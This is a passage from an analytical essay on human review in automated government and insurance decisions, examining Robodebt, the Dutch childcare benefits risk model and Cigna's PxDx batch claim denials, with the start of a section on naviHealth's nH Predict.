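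Politicians have used totals higher than 381,000, which is the better-defined figure for refunds. The New Daily (2023) reported that Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, spoke of 433,000 victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number at more than 500,000. Neither statement explains who counts as a victim. The totals could include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything, or people who received a letter but never a debt.

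Sources date Robodebt differently for similar reasons. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates it from July 2015 to November 2019, which includes the manual stage but not the earlier pilot. Accounts that start in 2016 leave out the year in which officers averaged incomes by hand.

### What officials said about checking

No official statement quoted here promised that an officer would examine each debt. Ministers and the department instead implied that the old safeguards remained.

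The broadest assurance was that nothing important had changed. In the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015, officials promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". According to the Royal Commission, ministers publicly maintained in early 2017 that the system had not changed at all. The Commission called this a falsehood. Glenn accepted that the two sets of records were matched as before. But the claim was true only of that first step, because officials no longer had to confirm the tax figure with the employer or the recipient before raising a debt. Someone who knew the older process could reasonably have taken "no change" to mean that officers were still making those enquiries.

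Departmental officers also defended averaging as a "last resort" in late 2016 and 2017. The phrase implied that someone had first tried to find the actual earnings, but the software averaged whenever the recipient did not supply acceptable figures, and the department no longer asked employers for them. Within about four months of the full launch, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, so it was the usual method.

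Pro Bono Australia reported that opposition politician Linda Burney quoted the minister as insisting in early 2017 that "the system is working well". The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including some based on averaging. It found he also knew that many recipients had not entered any information and that their debts were likely to be wrong.

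The denial most relevant to human review came that January, after a long-serving Centrelink worker spoke to a journalist. A summary of the worker's allegations said staff were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence the recipient or employer had already provided. The official media response called the worker's claims "incorrect". The Royal Commission judged that response "specious", because the department had recognised the need for a manual check and was introducing one. The Commission took the new check as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns. That is weaker than a finding that every officer had been forbidden to look at earlier evidence.

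The status of the letters also caused confusion. Press reports put the scheme's error rate at 20 per cent, or about 4,000 of 20,000 weekly notices, according to *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017). Glenn objected that the 20 per cent were people who had explained a mismatch after the first letter and then owed nothing. He considered the letter a reasonable request for an explanation. The figure therefore left out people who never answered and whose debts might have been wrong.

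The department's first letter used phrases such as "You need to tell us", which made it sound like more than a request. The Royal Commission found that the letters were not formal notices under any of the legal provisions for demanding information. The letters also gave too little warning of what would happen if the recipient did not reply.

### Why averaging had no legal basis

In 2017, the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, assured the Ombudsman that the system operated "in line with legislative requirements", but the Royal Commission found that it did not. Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement generally depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Someone with no wages in a fortnight was supposed to receive help for that fortnight, even if they had earned well earlier in the year.

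One provision of the law, section 1068-G8, allowed officials to use averaging to calculate entitlement in specific circumstances. In an internal paper of June 2014, the Department of Human Services relied on that provision to argue that legislation was no obstacle. The Royal Commission called this a "complete misunderstanding", because the provision did not cover everyone with a mismatch.

Outside those circumstances, an average could help to prove a debt only if other evidence showed that the person's income had been steady. The warehouse worker never earned A$1,000 in any fortnight. Nothing in the tax record showed that she had, and her failure to answer a letter didn't prove it either. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, also concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the recipient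 had earned a consistent income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The Federal Court made a similar declaration in the *Amato* case that November.

The ten per cent fee had a separate defect. To charge it, officials had to find that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. They assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report something. The department would have charged the warehouse worker the fee even though she had reported her income correctly.

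The government knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. A new law would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier.

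### Did removing people cause the harm?

The Royal Commission concluded that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That conclusion is harder to apply because officers were still raising debts manually under the same flawed method in 2015 and early 2016.

| Stage | Official involved before the debt? | Who had to establish fortnightly earnings? |
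|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Yes | The department, using payslips or employers' payroll records |
| Manual stage, from July 2015 | Yes | The recipient |
| Online system, from July 2016 | Usually no | The recipient |
| Later versions, 2017 to 2019 | In some cases | The recipient |

The burden of proof moved to recipients a year before officers lost their role in the decision. If the warehouse worker had moved house and missed her letter in late 2015, an officer could have averaged her income and raised the same debt as the software would have a year later. Removing the officer cannot explain that error, because the method did not require the officer to find out what she had earned.

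For people who answered, the loss of the officer probably mattered more. Mr S could have told an officer that he worked irregular shifts and claimed benefits only between them, whereas the online process let him confirm an annual total without understanding the consequences. An officer might also have noticed when the software counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name differed between records, or when it deleted income that a recipient had declared. According to iTnews, the Commission described the automation as extremely rigid and unable to depart from the actions its rules specified.

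Automation also increased the number of people exposed to the method. In the manual stage, officers dealt with about 100,000 mismatches in a year, or some 1,900 a week. The online system sent notifications at ten times that rate. Even an officer with poor instructions takes time over each case, which limits how many wrong debts an office can produce before complaints reach someone who can stop the process.

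Glenn's comparison of error rates cannot separate these effects. He found that about 20 per cent of people contacted owed nothing after explaining the mismatch, similar to the range of about 17 to 25 per cent under the older manual process between 2007 and 2010. But that comparison covers people who gave an explanation, and the two processes differed most for people who did not. When a recipient did not respond, an officer in the older process could contact the employer, whereas under Robodebt the department averaged the recipient's income.

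The complaints in his report show more directly how evidence could change a debt. Five people whose debts he lists were first asked to repay a total of about A$16,200. After reassessment they owed a total of about A$1,200, and two owed nothing. Glenn chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often reassessment reduced debts across the scheme. They do suggest that an officer's name on a debt from early 2016 is weak evidence of a real review unless the file also contains a payslip, a payroll record or some other proof of what the person earned in the fortnights concerned.

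## Could the official see why a case was flagged? The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Under Robodebt's online system, a debt could arise without any official looking at the case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did look at the applications that a computer model had flagged as risky. They could approve an application, change it or ask the parent for proof, but they did not know why the model had selected it.

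During the same years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. The evidence only partly supports the account that a biased model flagged the parents and officials signed whatever it produced. The tax office also pursued parents whom the model had not selected, and its reading of the law turned small mistakes into enormous debts.

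### An advance that could become a debt

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on the case by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, a division of the Belastingdienst, runs the scheme. The state covers up to 96 percent of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution.

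The office pays the benefit in advance, usually before anyone has checked the application. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess. Politicians chose this design so that parents would not have to wait, but it also made the scheme easy to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The office had already been giving fraud more attention since 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" reinforced this.

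Suppose a single mother on a low income has a childcare bill of €15,000 a year. The state advances her 96 percent, or €14,400, and she owes the nursery the remaining €600 but pays only €400. If the office recalculated her benefit on the €14,800 that the nursery received, she would be entitled to €14,208 and would have to repay €192. Under the office's reading of the law, she could lose the entire €14,400. The same shortfall in three successive years would leave her with a debt of €43,200.

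Amnesty International, drawing on a government advisory committee and a parliamentary inquiry, reports that a late or incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until 2019. The rule hit poorer parents hardest because they had received the most. A high-income family with the same €15,000 childcare bill would have received, and could have lost, about €5,000.

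### How the model selected applications

The office began using its risk classification model for childcare benefit and rent benefit in April 2013. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the State Secretary responsible for benefits explained to parliament how the model worked.

Each month the office's main computer system prepared draft decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. Before the office finalized these drafts, the model gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

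The score measured the risk of any error, innocent or deliberate. But Amnesty describes the model as a form of fraud monitoring, because the tax office treated such checks in its policy documents as a way to find both mistakes and abuse.

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, they included income, existing benefit debts, the number and age of the children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Each indicator's weight depended on how well it separated correct applications from incorrect ones in past cases. If errors had been more common when the distance was above, say, 10 kilometres, an application above that threshold received a higher score. Other values lowered the score.

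A small contribution by the parents often raised the score a great deal, because officials had found more errors in such applications. But the rules require only a small contribution from low-income families, so this indicator steered checks towards poorer parents.

The office's staff built the first version of the model from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. They later retrained it on thousands of further examples, including applications that the model had selected and some that the office had picked at random. The retraining relied entirely on officials' verdicts to determine which high scores had been justified. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that the office sometimes reduced a benefit wrongly because it had not properly recorded a parent's documents. Such a case could then have been used in retraining as an example of an incorrect application.

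Accounts differ on how many applications went to officials. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model passed on the 100 with the highest scores. The benefits office said that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. The State Secretary said the number depended on how many staff were available. The practice may have changed over the years. Drafts that did not go to an official became formal decisions automatically.

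Selection itself could delay payment. A parent with a new application might wait a month, sometimes several, for the first payment. Someone who already received the benefit kept the existing amount, but any increase had to wait until the check was finished. Amnesty's statement that selection immediately suspended payments is too broad, because it doesn't apply to existing recipients.

The office stopped using the model in November 2019, when it moved the officials to work on a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It formally shut the model down in July 2020 because the office had not adequately documented the privacy risks.

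### Citizenship as a risk indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch citizenship had more trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. People with Dutch citizenship and a second nationality counted as Dutch. Everyone else received a higher risk score, whatever their nationality. The director of the benefits office said that the indicator alone could not produce a high score.

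The data protection authority obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the points for each indicator. The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for one value of the citizenship indicator and minus 1 for the other. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch citizenship, since the director said lacking it raised the risk. They also went to people whose nationality was missing or unknown.

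The authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Citizenship alone could not establish whether someone was entitled to the benefit. A Swede registered with a Dutch municipality met the residence condition, but the indicator treated her like someone with no right to live in the country. The office could have combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, which would have predicted entitlement more accurately. (The authority later fined the Finance Minister over the handling of nationality data, as Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reported.)

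Amnesty goes further and describes the use of citizenship as racial profiling, arguing that nationality is part of what defines an ethnic group. The authority had considered whether there was discrimination by race or ethnicity and found insufficient evidence of it. Both agree that the model treated people differently because of their nationality without adequate justification.

The indicator gradually lost its predictive value, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. People without Dutch citizenship were still overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, according to an explanation the office prepared in late 2019. So were single parents, city dwellers, families with incomes below €20,000 and those with several children in care for many hours. The State Secretary attributed this partly to low-income families receiving the largest benefits,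 but she could not rule out bias.

### What the official knew

Amnesty found that officials received no information about why an application had a high score. Its source is the data protection authority, which had concluded that officials could not see which indicators produced the score. The authority relied on written statements from the tax office, including one that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". The State Secretary later said that officials did not know the score either.

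These accounts agree, but they all originate with the organisation that ran the model, whose statements have not always been reliable. In July 2017 the tax office told the authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The admission about uninformed officials is easier to believe, since it exposes a weakness in the office's own procedure. The Ministerie van Financiën has not contested the authority's findings, and in another letter, from December 2021, it recalled that the State Secretary had endorsed the authority's conclusions.

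Amnesty calls the model a black box because its users could not see how it worked. The official handling the application could not see this, but the scorecards existed elsewhere in the office, and someone could have told the official which indicators had contributed most to a score. The official therefore lacked an explanation because of how the office chose to organise the work, not because the model learned from examples.

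Suppose the single mother's application scored highly because the nursery was 40 kilometres from her home. An official who knew this could have asked her about the distance and learned that she worked next door to the nursery. Without knowing the reason, the official had to search the whole application for a problem and might have found the unpaid €200 instead.

According to Amnesty, the tax office often refused to tell parents which information it considered wrong or which evidence was missing. The model's opacity does not excuse this, because an official who could not explain the score could still have named the missing document.

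Hiding the score from officials had one advantage, which was that they could not simply follow it. The director of the benefits office described their task as deciding whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit. Officials compared the application with the legal requirements. If they found a problem, they could request proof by letter or telephone, or invite the parent to the office. They could then approve the application in full or in part.

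Lack of time seems to have been less of a problem, because the office adjusted the number of applications it selected to the staff available. Individual officials may still have had too little time, and the State Secretary acknowledged that some cases took long and that the office lost evidence.

The data protection authority considered the official's involvement enough to take the selected applications outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Its reasoning on that point did not consider whether an official could meaningfully review an application without knowing why it was selected or what score it had received. The benefits office would have had trouble meeting the standard that the authority set for officials in its 2024 advice on selection tools.

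In September 2021 the office decided to try out a new model on 500 applications for rent benefit. It used no variable weights and did not learn from past verdicts. The official would know why the model had selected an application and would tell the applicant.

### The fraud team and the clients of an agency

A separate team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), was set up in 2013 with staff from several parts of the tax office. It looked for people who arranged false claims on a large scale, and it often suspected childcare agencies.

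The team's cases began with tips from the police, municipal health services or other parts of the tax office. A tip might concern incomplete contracts, childminders who reported impossible hours, or several people's accounts being opened from one internet address. The team then collected data on the applicants it linked to the tip, including their income, family, bank accounts and nationality. From 2014, it summarised the results in an internal document called a quick-scan.

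This way of working could put people under suspicion because of someone else's conduct. If three childminders at an agency with 200 client families reported impossible hours, that would be a reason to examine the families who used those three, but little reason to suspect the rest. According to Amnesty, however, the tax office treated people with shared characteristics as a homogeneous group and suspected all of them of organised fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh.

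Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports the tax office's explanation that the CAF team sometimes requested risk scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications, but did not use them to select cases. The scores could still have strengthened an existing suspicion. Until October 2018, citizenship also affected the scores, so a group of foreign parents could look suspicious both because of the nationality column in the team's spreadsheet and because of their scores.

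Staff recorded nationality because they thought a group with the same background might be a sign of organised abuse. The data protection authority found nothing in the spreadsheets and quick-scans to support this idea, and no evidence that the information had ever helped an investigation.

In two cases from early 2014, staff requested data on everyone of a particular nationality who had applied for benefits. The first, called Arena, began with false deductions for charitable gifts on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The tax office had traced the returns to one internet address, which it linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, and it suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaian taxpayers. The benefits office then retrieved the records of Ghanaian citizens who had applied for benefits, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit, at least 40 times the number of people with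 the false deductions. The quick-scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. The tax office said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the authority could not verify this.

The second case, Beilen, had consequences for individuals. Two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud investigation had become active again, so the office requested the records of all Bulgarian citizens who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding months. It found 363, classified 246 as risky and decided to send them what it called a "counter letter".

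In July 2013, the office had also ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality. An employee later deleted these queries and their results, citing data protection rules, so the authority could not establish how long the counts had continued or what staff had done with them.

Parents and agencies outside the tax office noticed the pattern. Nextens, reporting on an investigation by RTL Nieuws and Trouw, describes a nursery in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, and almost all of those parents were of foreign descent. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered that the tax office kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. The nursery's figures are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show how the office chose those parents, and they would be less striking if most families at the nursery were of foreign descent.

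It is also unclear from the team's records how much nationality influenced its decisions. Staff discussed the quick-scans every two weeks and chose the next step mainly from experience, without a fixed policy. The data protection authority read the minutes from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had determined those choices, but staff had kept no minutes in the team's first years, before 2018. In June 2019 the managers of the benefits office ended the use of nationality in these queries. The tax office has since said it went too far in its fight against fraud.

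### How a large debt became proof of bad faith

A parent who owed the tax office money could normally ask to repay it in instalments. The office refused this to people it considered guilty of "intent or gross negligence". Finding intent would ordinarily mean looking at what the parent knew and did. According to Amnesty's account of the parliamentary inquiry, the office instead applied the label by default to parents it already regarded as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000. It did this to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

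The single mother in the example would exceed both limits. She had received €14,400 because her income was low, and the office had demanded all of it back over an unpaid €200. If the office also regarded her as a fraudster, it would be treating the size of her debt as evidence of her intentions. She would then have to repay at once, which she was less able to do than a richer parent with a smaller debt.

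How officials came to regard someone as a fraudster is less clear. Amnesty says an official who reviewed a flagged application could label the applicant a fraudster, however minor the error. The data protection authority's report does not confirm this. Its description of the manual check mentions approvals, corrections and requests for documents, but not this power. Amnesty also cites the parliamentary inquiry, so the claim may be right.

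The office had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover the costs. Amnesty argues that this encouraged it to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. Officials may therefore have had the formal power to excuse a mistake but little incentive to use it.

### Which harms began with a flag?

| Harm | What could start it | What people or rules added |
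|---|---|---|
| A new payment or an increase came late | The model flagged the application | Slow handling |
| The office wrongly reduced a benefit | A flag, followed by a request for documents | Staff lost documents or failed to record them |
| The office reclaimed an entire benefit | A flag, a fraud tip or a check after the end of the year | The all-or-nothing reading of the law |
| Clients of an agency came under suspicion together | A tip about the agency | The fraud team's decision to investigate the group |
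| A parent could not repay in instalments | A large debt | A fixed threshold in place of an inquiry into intent |

Only the delay followed directly from the flag. The other harms occurred only after an official took a further step or the office applied a rule. The model played no part in checks after the end of the year, because the office used it only for provisional payments.

### Machine or law?

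On one reading of the scandal, the officials were a nominal check on the model. They did not know why it had sent them a particular application, and a disproportionate number of the applications it sent came from poor and foreign families. Because officials were involved, the office could say that no automated decision had taken place. Under the four-question test, a review is nominal if the reviewer does not know why the case was flagged.

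But there is little evidence that the officials simply confirmed what the model suggested. They could not see the score, and the model did not propose a decision for them to approve. The history of the citizenship indicator also suggests that they cleared many applications. The State Secretary explained that the indicator lost influence because the model kept receiving examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship. These examples show that foreign citizenship did not automatically lead to a finding of error, but some may have come from the random checks, so they cannot be used to determine how often officials cleared a flagged application.

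On the other reading, officials and the law caused most of the damage and the model had a smaller role. The State Secretary's letter supports this, saying that checks meant to prevent large reclaims had often produced them, because the law was applied so strictly that a small error could have major consequences for the right to the benefit. A ministry might prefer to blame legislation rather than its own discriminatory software, but she also conceded that the model may have been biased. Amnesty, the model's most prominent critic, also describes it as a small but important part of the scandal.

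A rough calculation supports this. If the model had passed on 100 childcare applications every month from April 2013 to October 2019, officials would have received 7,900. By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. To have selected all of them, the model would have had to pick more than 530 different families a month, every one of whom later came forward. The office may well have checked more than 100 applications in many months, and not everyone who came forward had necessarily suffered an injustice. Even so, a large share of the cases probably began in some other way.

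If the official had known that the single mother's application scored highly because of the distance to the nursery, the check might have ended with a question about her job. But if the official had still noticed the missing €200, knowing the reason for the flag would not have reduced the debt. Without the model, she might not have been checked that month, but the office might have found the shortfall after the end of the year. Under a proportionate reading of the law, she would have owed €192 however the office found the mistake.

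The second reading therefore better explains the size of the debts, while the first helps explain who faced checks. The model made poor and foreign parents more likely to encounter a rule that could ruin them. Measuring its contribution would require knowing how often officials approved flagged applications unchanged, and whether each affected family's trouble began with a flag, a tip or a year-end check.

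## Was there time to examine the case? Cigna's batch denials

The officials in the Dutch benefits office had some time to examine an application but did not know why the model had selected it. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer that covers or administers plans for about 18 million people, knew that the software had picked out a bill because the diagnosis on it did not match an approved list. But they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, according to internal records described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica.

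Cigna says that figure is wrong and that the article misrepresents a simple payment tool. The two sides disagree more about what the doctors contributed to the process than about how it works.

### How a bill became a refusal

The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who had advised insurers on saving money, developed it with his team after Cigna brought him in around 2010. Until then, staff typically entered a claim into the system, a nurse screened it and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer to review claims) decided whether to refuse it on medical grounds. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. Cigna therefore saved money by simply paying small bills.

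Muney's team drew up a list that pairs tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts them. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks the pair against the list. Cigna pays automatically if the pair is on the list, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director for refusal. The director electronically signs many refusals at once, and Cigna sends out the letters. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do ..."

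Suppose the list accepts a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for tiredness. A tired patient takes an epilepsy drug that can lower vitamin D, so her doctor orders the test. The drug is in her medical records, but the bill gives only the codes for the test and for tiredness, so the software finds no match. A medical director would have to open her records to see why she needed the test.

### Why a doctor had to sign

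The software had already finished the matching, so the signature added nothing to it. Cigna needed the signature because PxDx letters told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, and many states have laws requiring a clinician to review refusals made on that ground. Those laws would generally not have applied if Cigna had refused the bills only for a missing or invalid code.

The patients who sued Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company's own policies also promised that only "a Medical Director" would make decisions on medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this condition because its doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. In 2025 a federal judge rejected that reading, before either side had proved its account of the facts. That reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according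 to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Muney told the reporters that no "doc or nurse" reviewed PxDx claims, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" requiring many more medical directors. Another former official, who had helped conceive the programme, said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

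### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

The company records cover January and February 2022, when Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx. One doctor refused 121,000 of them, about 60,000 a month. Two others refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so the three together signed at least 264,000 refusals.

| Time per refusal | One doctor's 60,000 in a month | All 300,000 in two months |
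|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| 30 seconds | 500 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 hours | 25,000 hours |

At five minutes per claim, the busiest doctor would have needed more than two and a half years of full-time work, at roughly 160 hours a month, to review one month's denials.

The count is damaging even without the 1.2 seconds. If that doctor had spent all 160 hours on PxDx, each claim could have received 9.6 seconds on average. To defend the review as an individual examination, Cigna would have to show that the count is wrong, that other people read the claims, or that 9.6 seconds is enough.

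The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim may not be exact. A counter in the online article shows how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader had the page open. One saved copy shows 6,618 denials after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds, which is 1.2 claims per second, or about 0.8 seconds per claim. Whoever built the counter may have mistaken seconds per claim for claims per second. The former doctor's estimate of 50 claims in 10 seconds works out to 0.2 seconds each. These speeds can't all describe the same average, but each is too fast for anyone to open a medical record.

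### What an average can prove

The 1.2 seconds is an average, so the doctors might have studied a few claims carefully and signed the rest unread. But they could not have studied many. At that average, 300,000 refusals take 360,000 seconds, which is enough for five-minute reviews of only 1,200 claims, or 0.4 percent, with no time left for the rest. If the figure is even roughly right, review was nominal for nearly all of these claims, though the average doesn't prove that a doctor ignored any particular patient's bill.

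The article also doesn't explain what Cigna timed. If timing started only when a doctor opened the signing screen, it would have missed any reading done beforehand. The limit of 9.6 seconds for the busiest doctor would still apply.

When claims are denied in batches, a low average time per claim doesn't rule out medical thinking. Suppose 5,000 claims are for the same test with the same unlisted diagnosis. A doctor could spend an hour on the research about that pairing, decide that the test is useless for that diagnosis, and sign all 5,000 refusals together. The average would be 0.72 seconds per claim. But the doctor would have considered only the general rule, and would still refuse the patient on the epilepsy drug without knowing that the patient was taking it.

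Nor does speed prove that the refusals were wrong. A test can be unnecessary whether or not anybody reads the file.

As with Medicare's WISeR pilot, establishing whether the doctors examined the claims would take records of which files they opened, how long they spent on each claim and how many proposed denials they declined to sign. If they had signed 300,000 of 310,000 proposed denials, the 10,000 disagreements would be hard to explain if they were only clicking. If they had signed every one, either the software never made a mistake that a doctor could see or the doctors weren't looking for mistakes. The spreadsheet that the reporters saw lists how many PxDx cases each medical director handled. According to former Cigna doctors, all of those cases were denials. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

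Cigna's own account of its reviews does not mention medical records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company says that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims they received did not even include the patient's race and gender. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about how carefully the doctors reviewed this limited information.

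### Cigna's defence

Cigna has a reasonable case that most of these bills never needed a doctor's review. Cigna says on its web page about the process that PxDx applies to about 50 inexpensive tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening, which its published policies cover only for specific diagnoses. More than 200 diagnosis codes qualify a patient for a vitamin D test. If a doctor bills for the test without using any of them, refusing payment seems more like applying a rule the doctor could have read than second-guessing the doctor. The doctor can resubmit the bill with a corrected code, or appeal. The patient has already had the treatment, and a provider in Cigna's network should not pass on the cost. Cigna (2023) added in a July press release that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 percent of its claims.

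The company also says that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. This is compatible with the reporters' figures. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6 percent, the software would have processed 5 million claims in the two months and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor. Most patients would have benefited from a fast decision, and the doctors could still have spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

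For at least one test, PxDx could not have sped up payment, because Cigna was already paying without review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. A company presentation described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review." It estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test. PxDx may well have sped up payment for other procedures that a nurse used to screen.

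The small size of the bills explains why Cigna did not want to pay a doctor to read the files, but it doesn't excuse the company from a review that the law or its own policy required. California's clinician rule makes no exception for cheap services. A bill that is small for an insurer can also be large for a patient. The 2014 presentation included a warning about "increased out of pocket costs", and in the court filing Cigna accepted that providers outside its network might have billed patients for the unpaid amount.

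The argument that PxDx only checked codes conflicts with the reason Cigna gave for the refusals. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". If the process only compared codes, nobody made the medical judgement stated in the letters. If the medical directors did make that judgement, it matters how much time they had and what they could see.

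Cigna says that Medicare runs a similar process and refuses mismatched bills administratively, without offering the doctor a conversation. Rucker and colleagues say that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded bills but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right about Medicare, its argument that PxDx is the better process relies on its medical directors, who it says "review the claims where codes don't match".

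**Did the article misdescribe PxDx?** When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" and declined to elaborate. When it asked the court to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) relied on a different sentence in the article, which said that PxDx let it "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". That sentence is about whether the plans covered the tests, not whether a doctor had examined the claims. In the 2025 filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that evidence from the case would show this, but gave no other figure.

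The company also objects to the word "algorithm" and says that the software uses no artificial intelligence. The second claim is probably right, since looking up two codes in a table requires none. Neither point changes how long a doctor needs to read a file.

Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that any savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. The reporters found no bonus for denials, but they did find that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to open files would have cleared fewer cases.

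### When someone did look at the file

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by the medical director who refused 121,000 claims in two months.

He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. But the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna paid for it.

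One case can't establish how often PxDx refusals were wrong, but this one suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. The Cigna doctor who handled the appeal cited the patient's records and still reached a conclusion that the outside reviewer rejected. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

### PxDx since 2023

Cigna defended PxDx after the article appeared and did not announce that it was withdrawing the system. The company's web page still described PxDx in the present tense in September 2025. The page and the press release give percentages of claims paid and refused, but not monthly totals for individual doctors or review times. It is therefore unclear whether the doctors now spend longer on each refusal than they did in early 2022.

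Patients may be able to tell whether PxDx produced their refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The letter shows which rule the software applied, but not whether the doctor who signed it opened the patient's file.

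The lawsuit could produce that information. Its *Joint Stipulation* (2025) shows that the two sides were still working out in August 2025 how Cigna would search its documents. They had proposed to finish gathering evidence by May 2026.

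## Was the reviewer free to disagree? nH Predict and nursing care

Cigna's doctors had almost no time to look at a patient's file. By contrast, staff at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing home stays for Medicare Advantage insurers, gathered medical records, spoke to patients and sometimes argued for a longer stay. But nH Predict had already estimated when each patient would be ready to leave, and former staff say managers penalised them if patients stayed much longer.

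The insurers dispute this. Most of the public evidence about naviHealth's internal practices comes from two reporters for the health news site STAT, who obtained company documents and interviewed former employees (Ross and Herman, 2023).

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

A care coordinator, also called a case manager, describes the patient to the program. Ross and Herman recount one session in which the patient was a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The coordinator entered his diagnoses and answered questions about whether he could eat with a spoon, understand a newspaper and get to the toilet. Within minutes, the program compared him with similar people in a database of about six million earlier patients and estimated a stay of 17 days.

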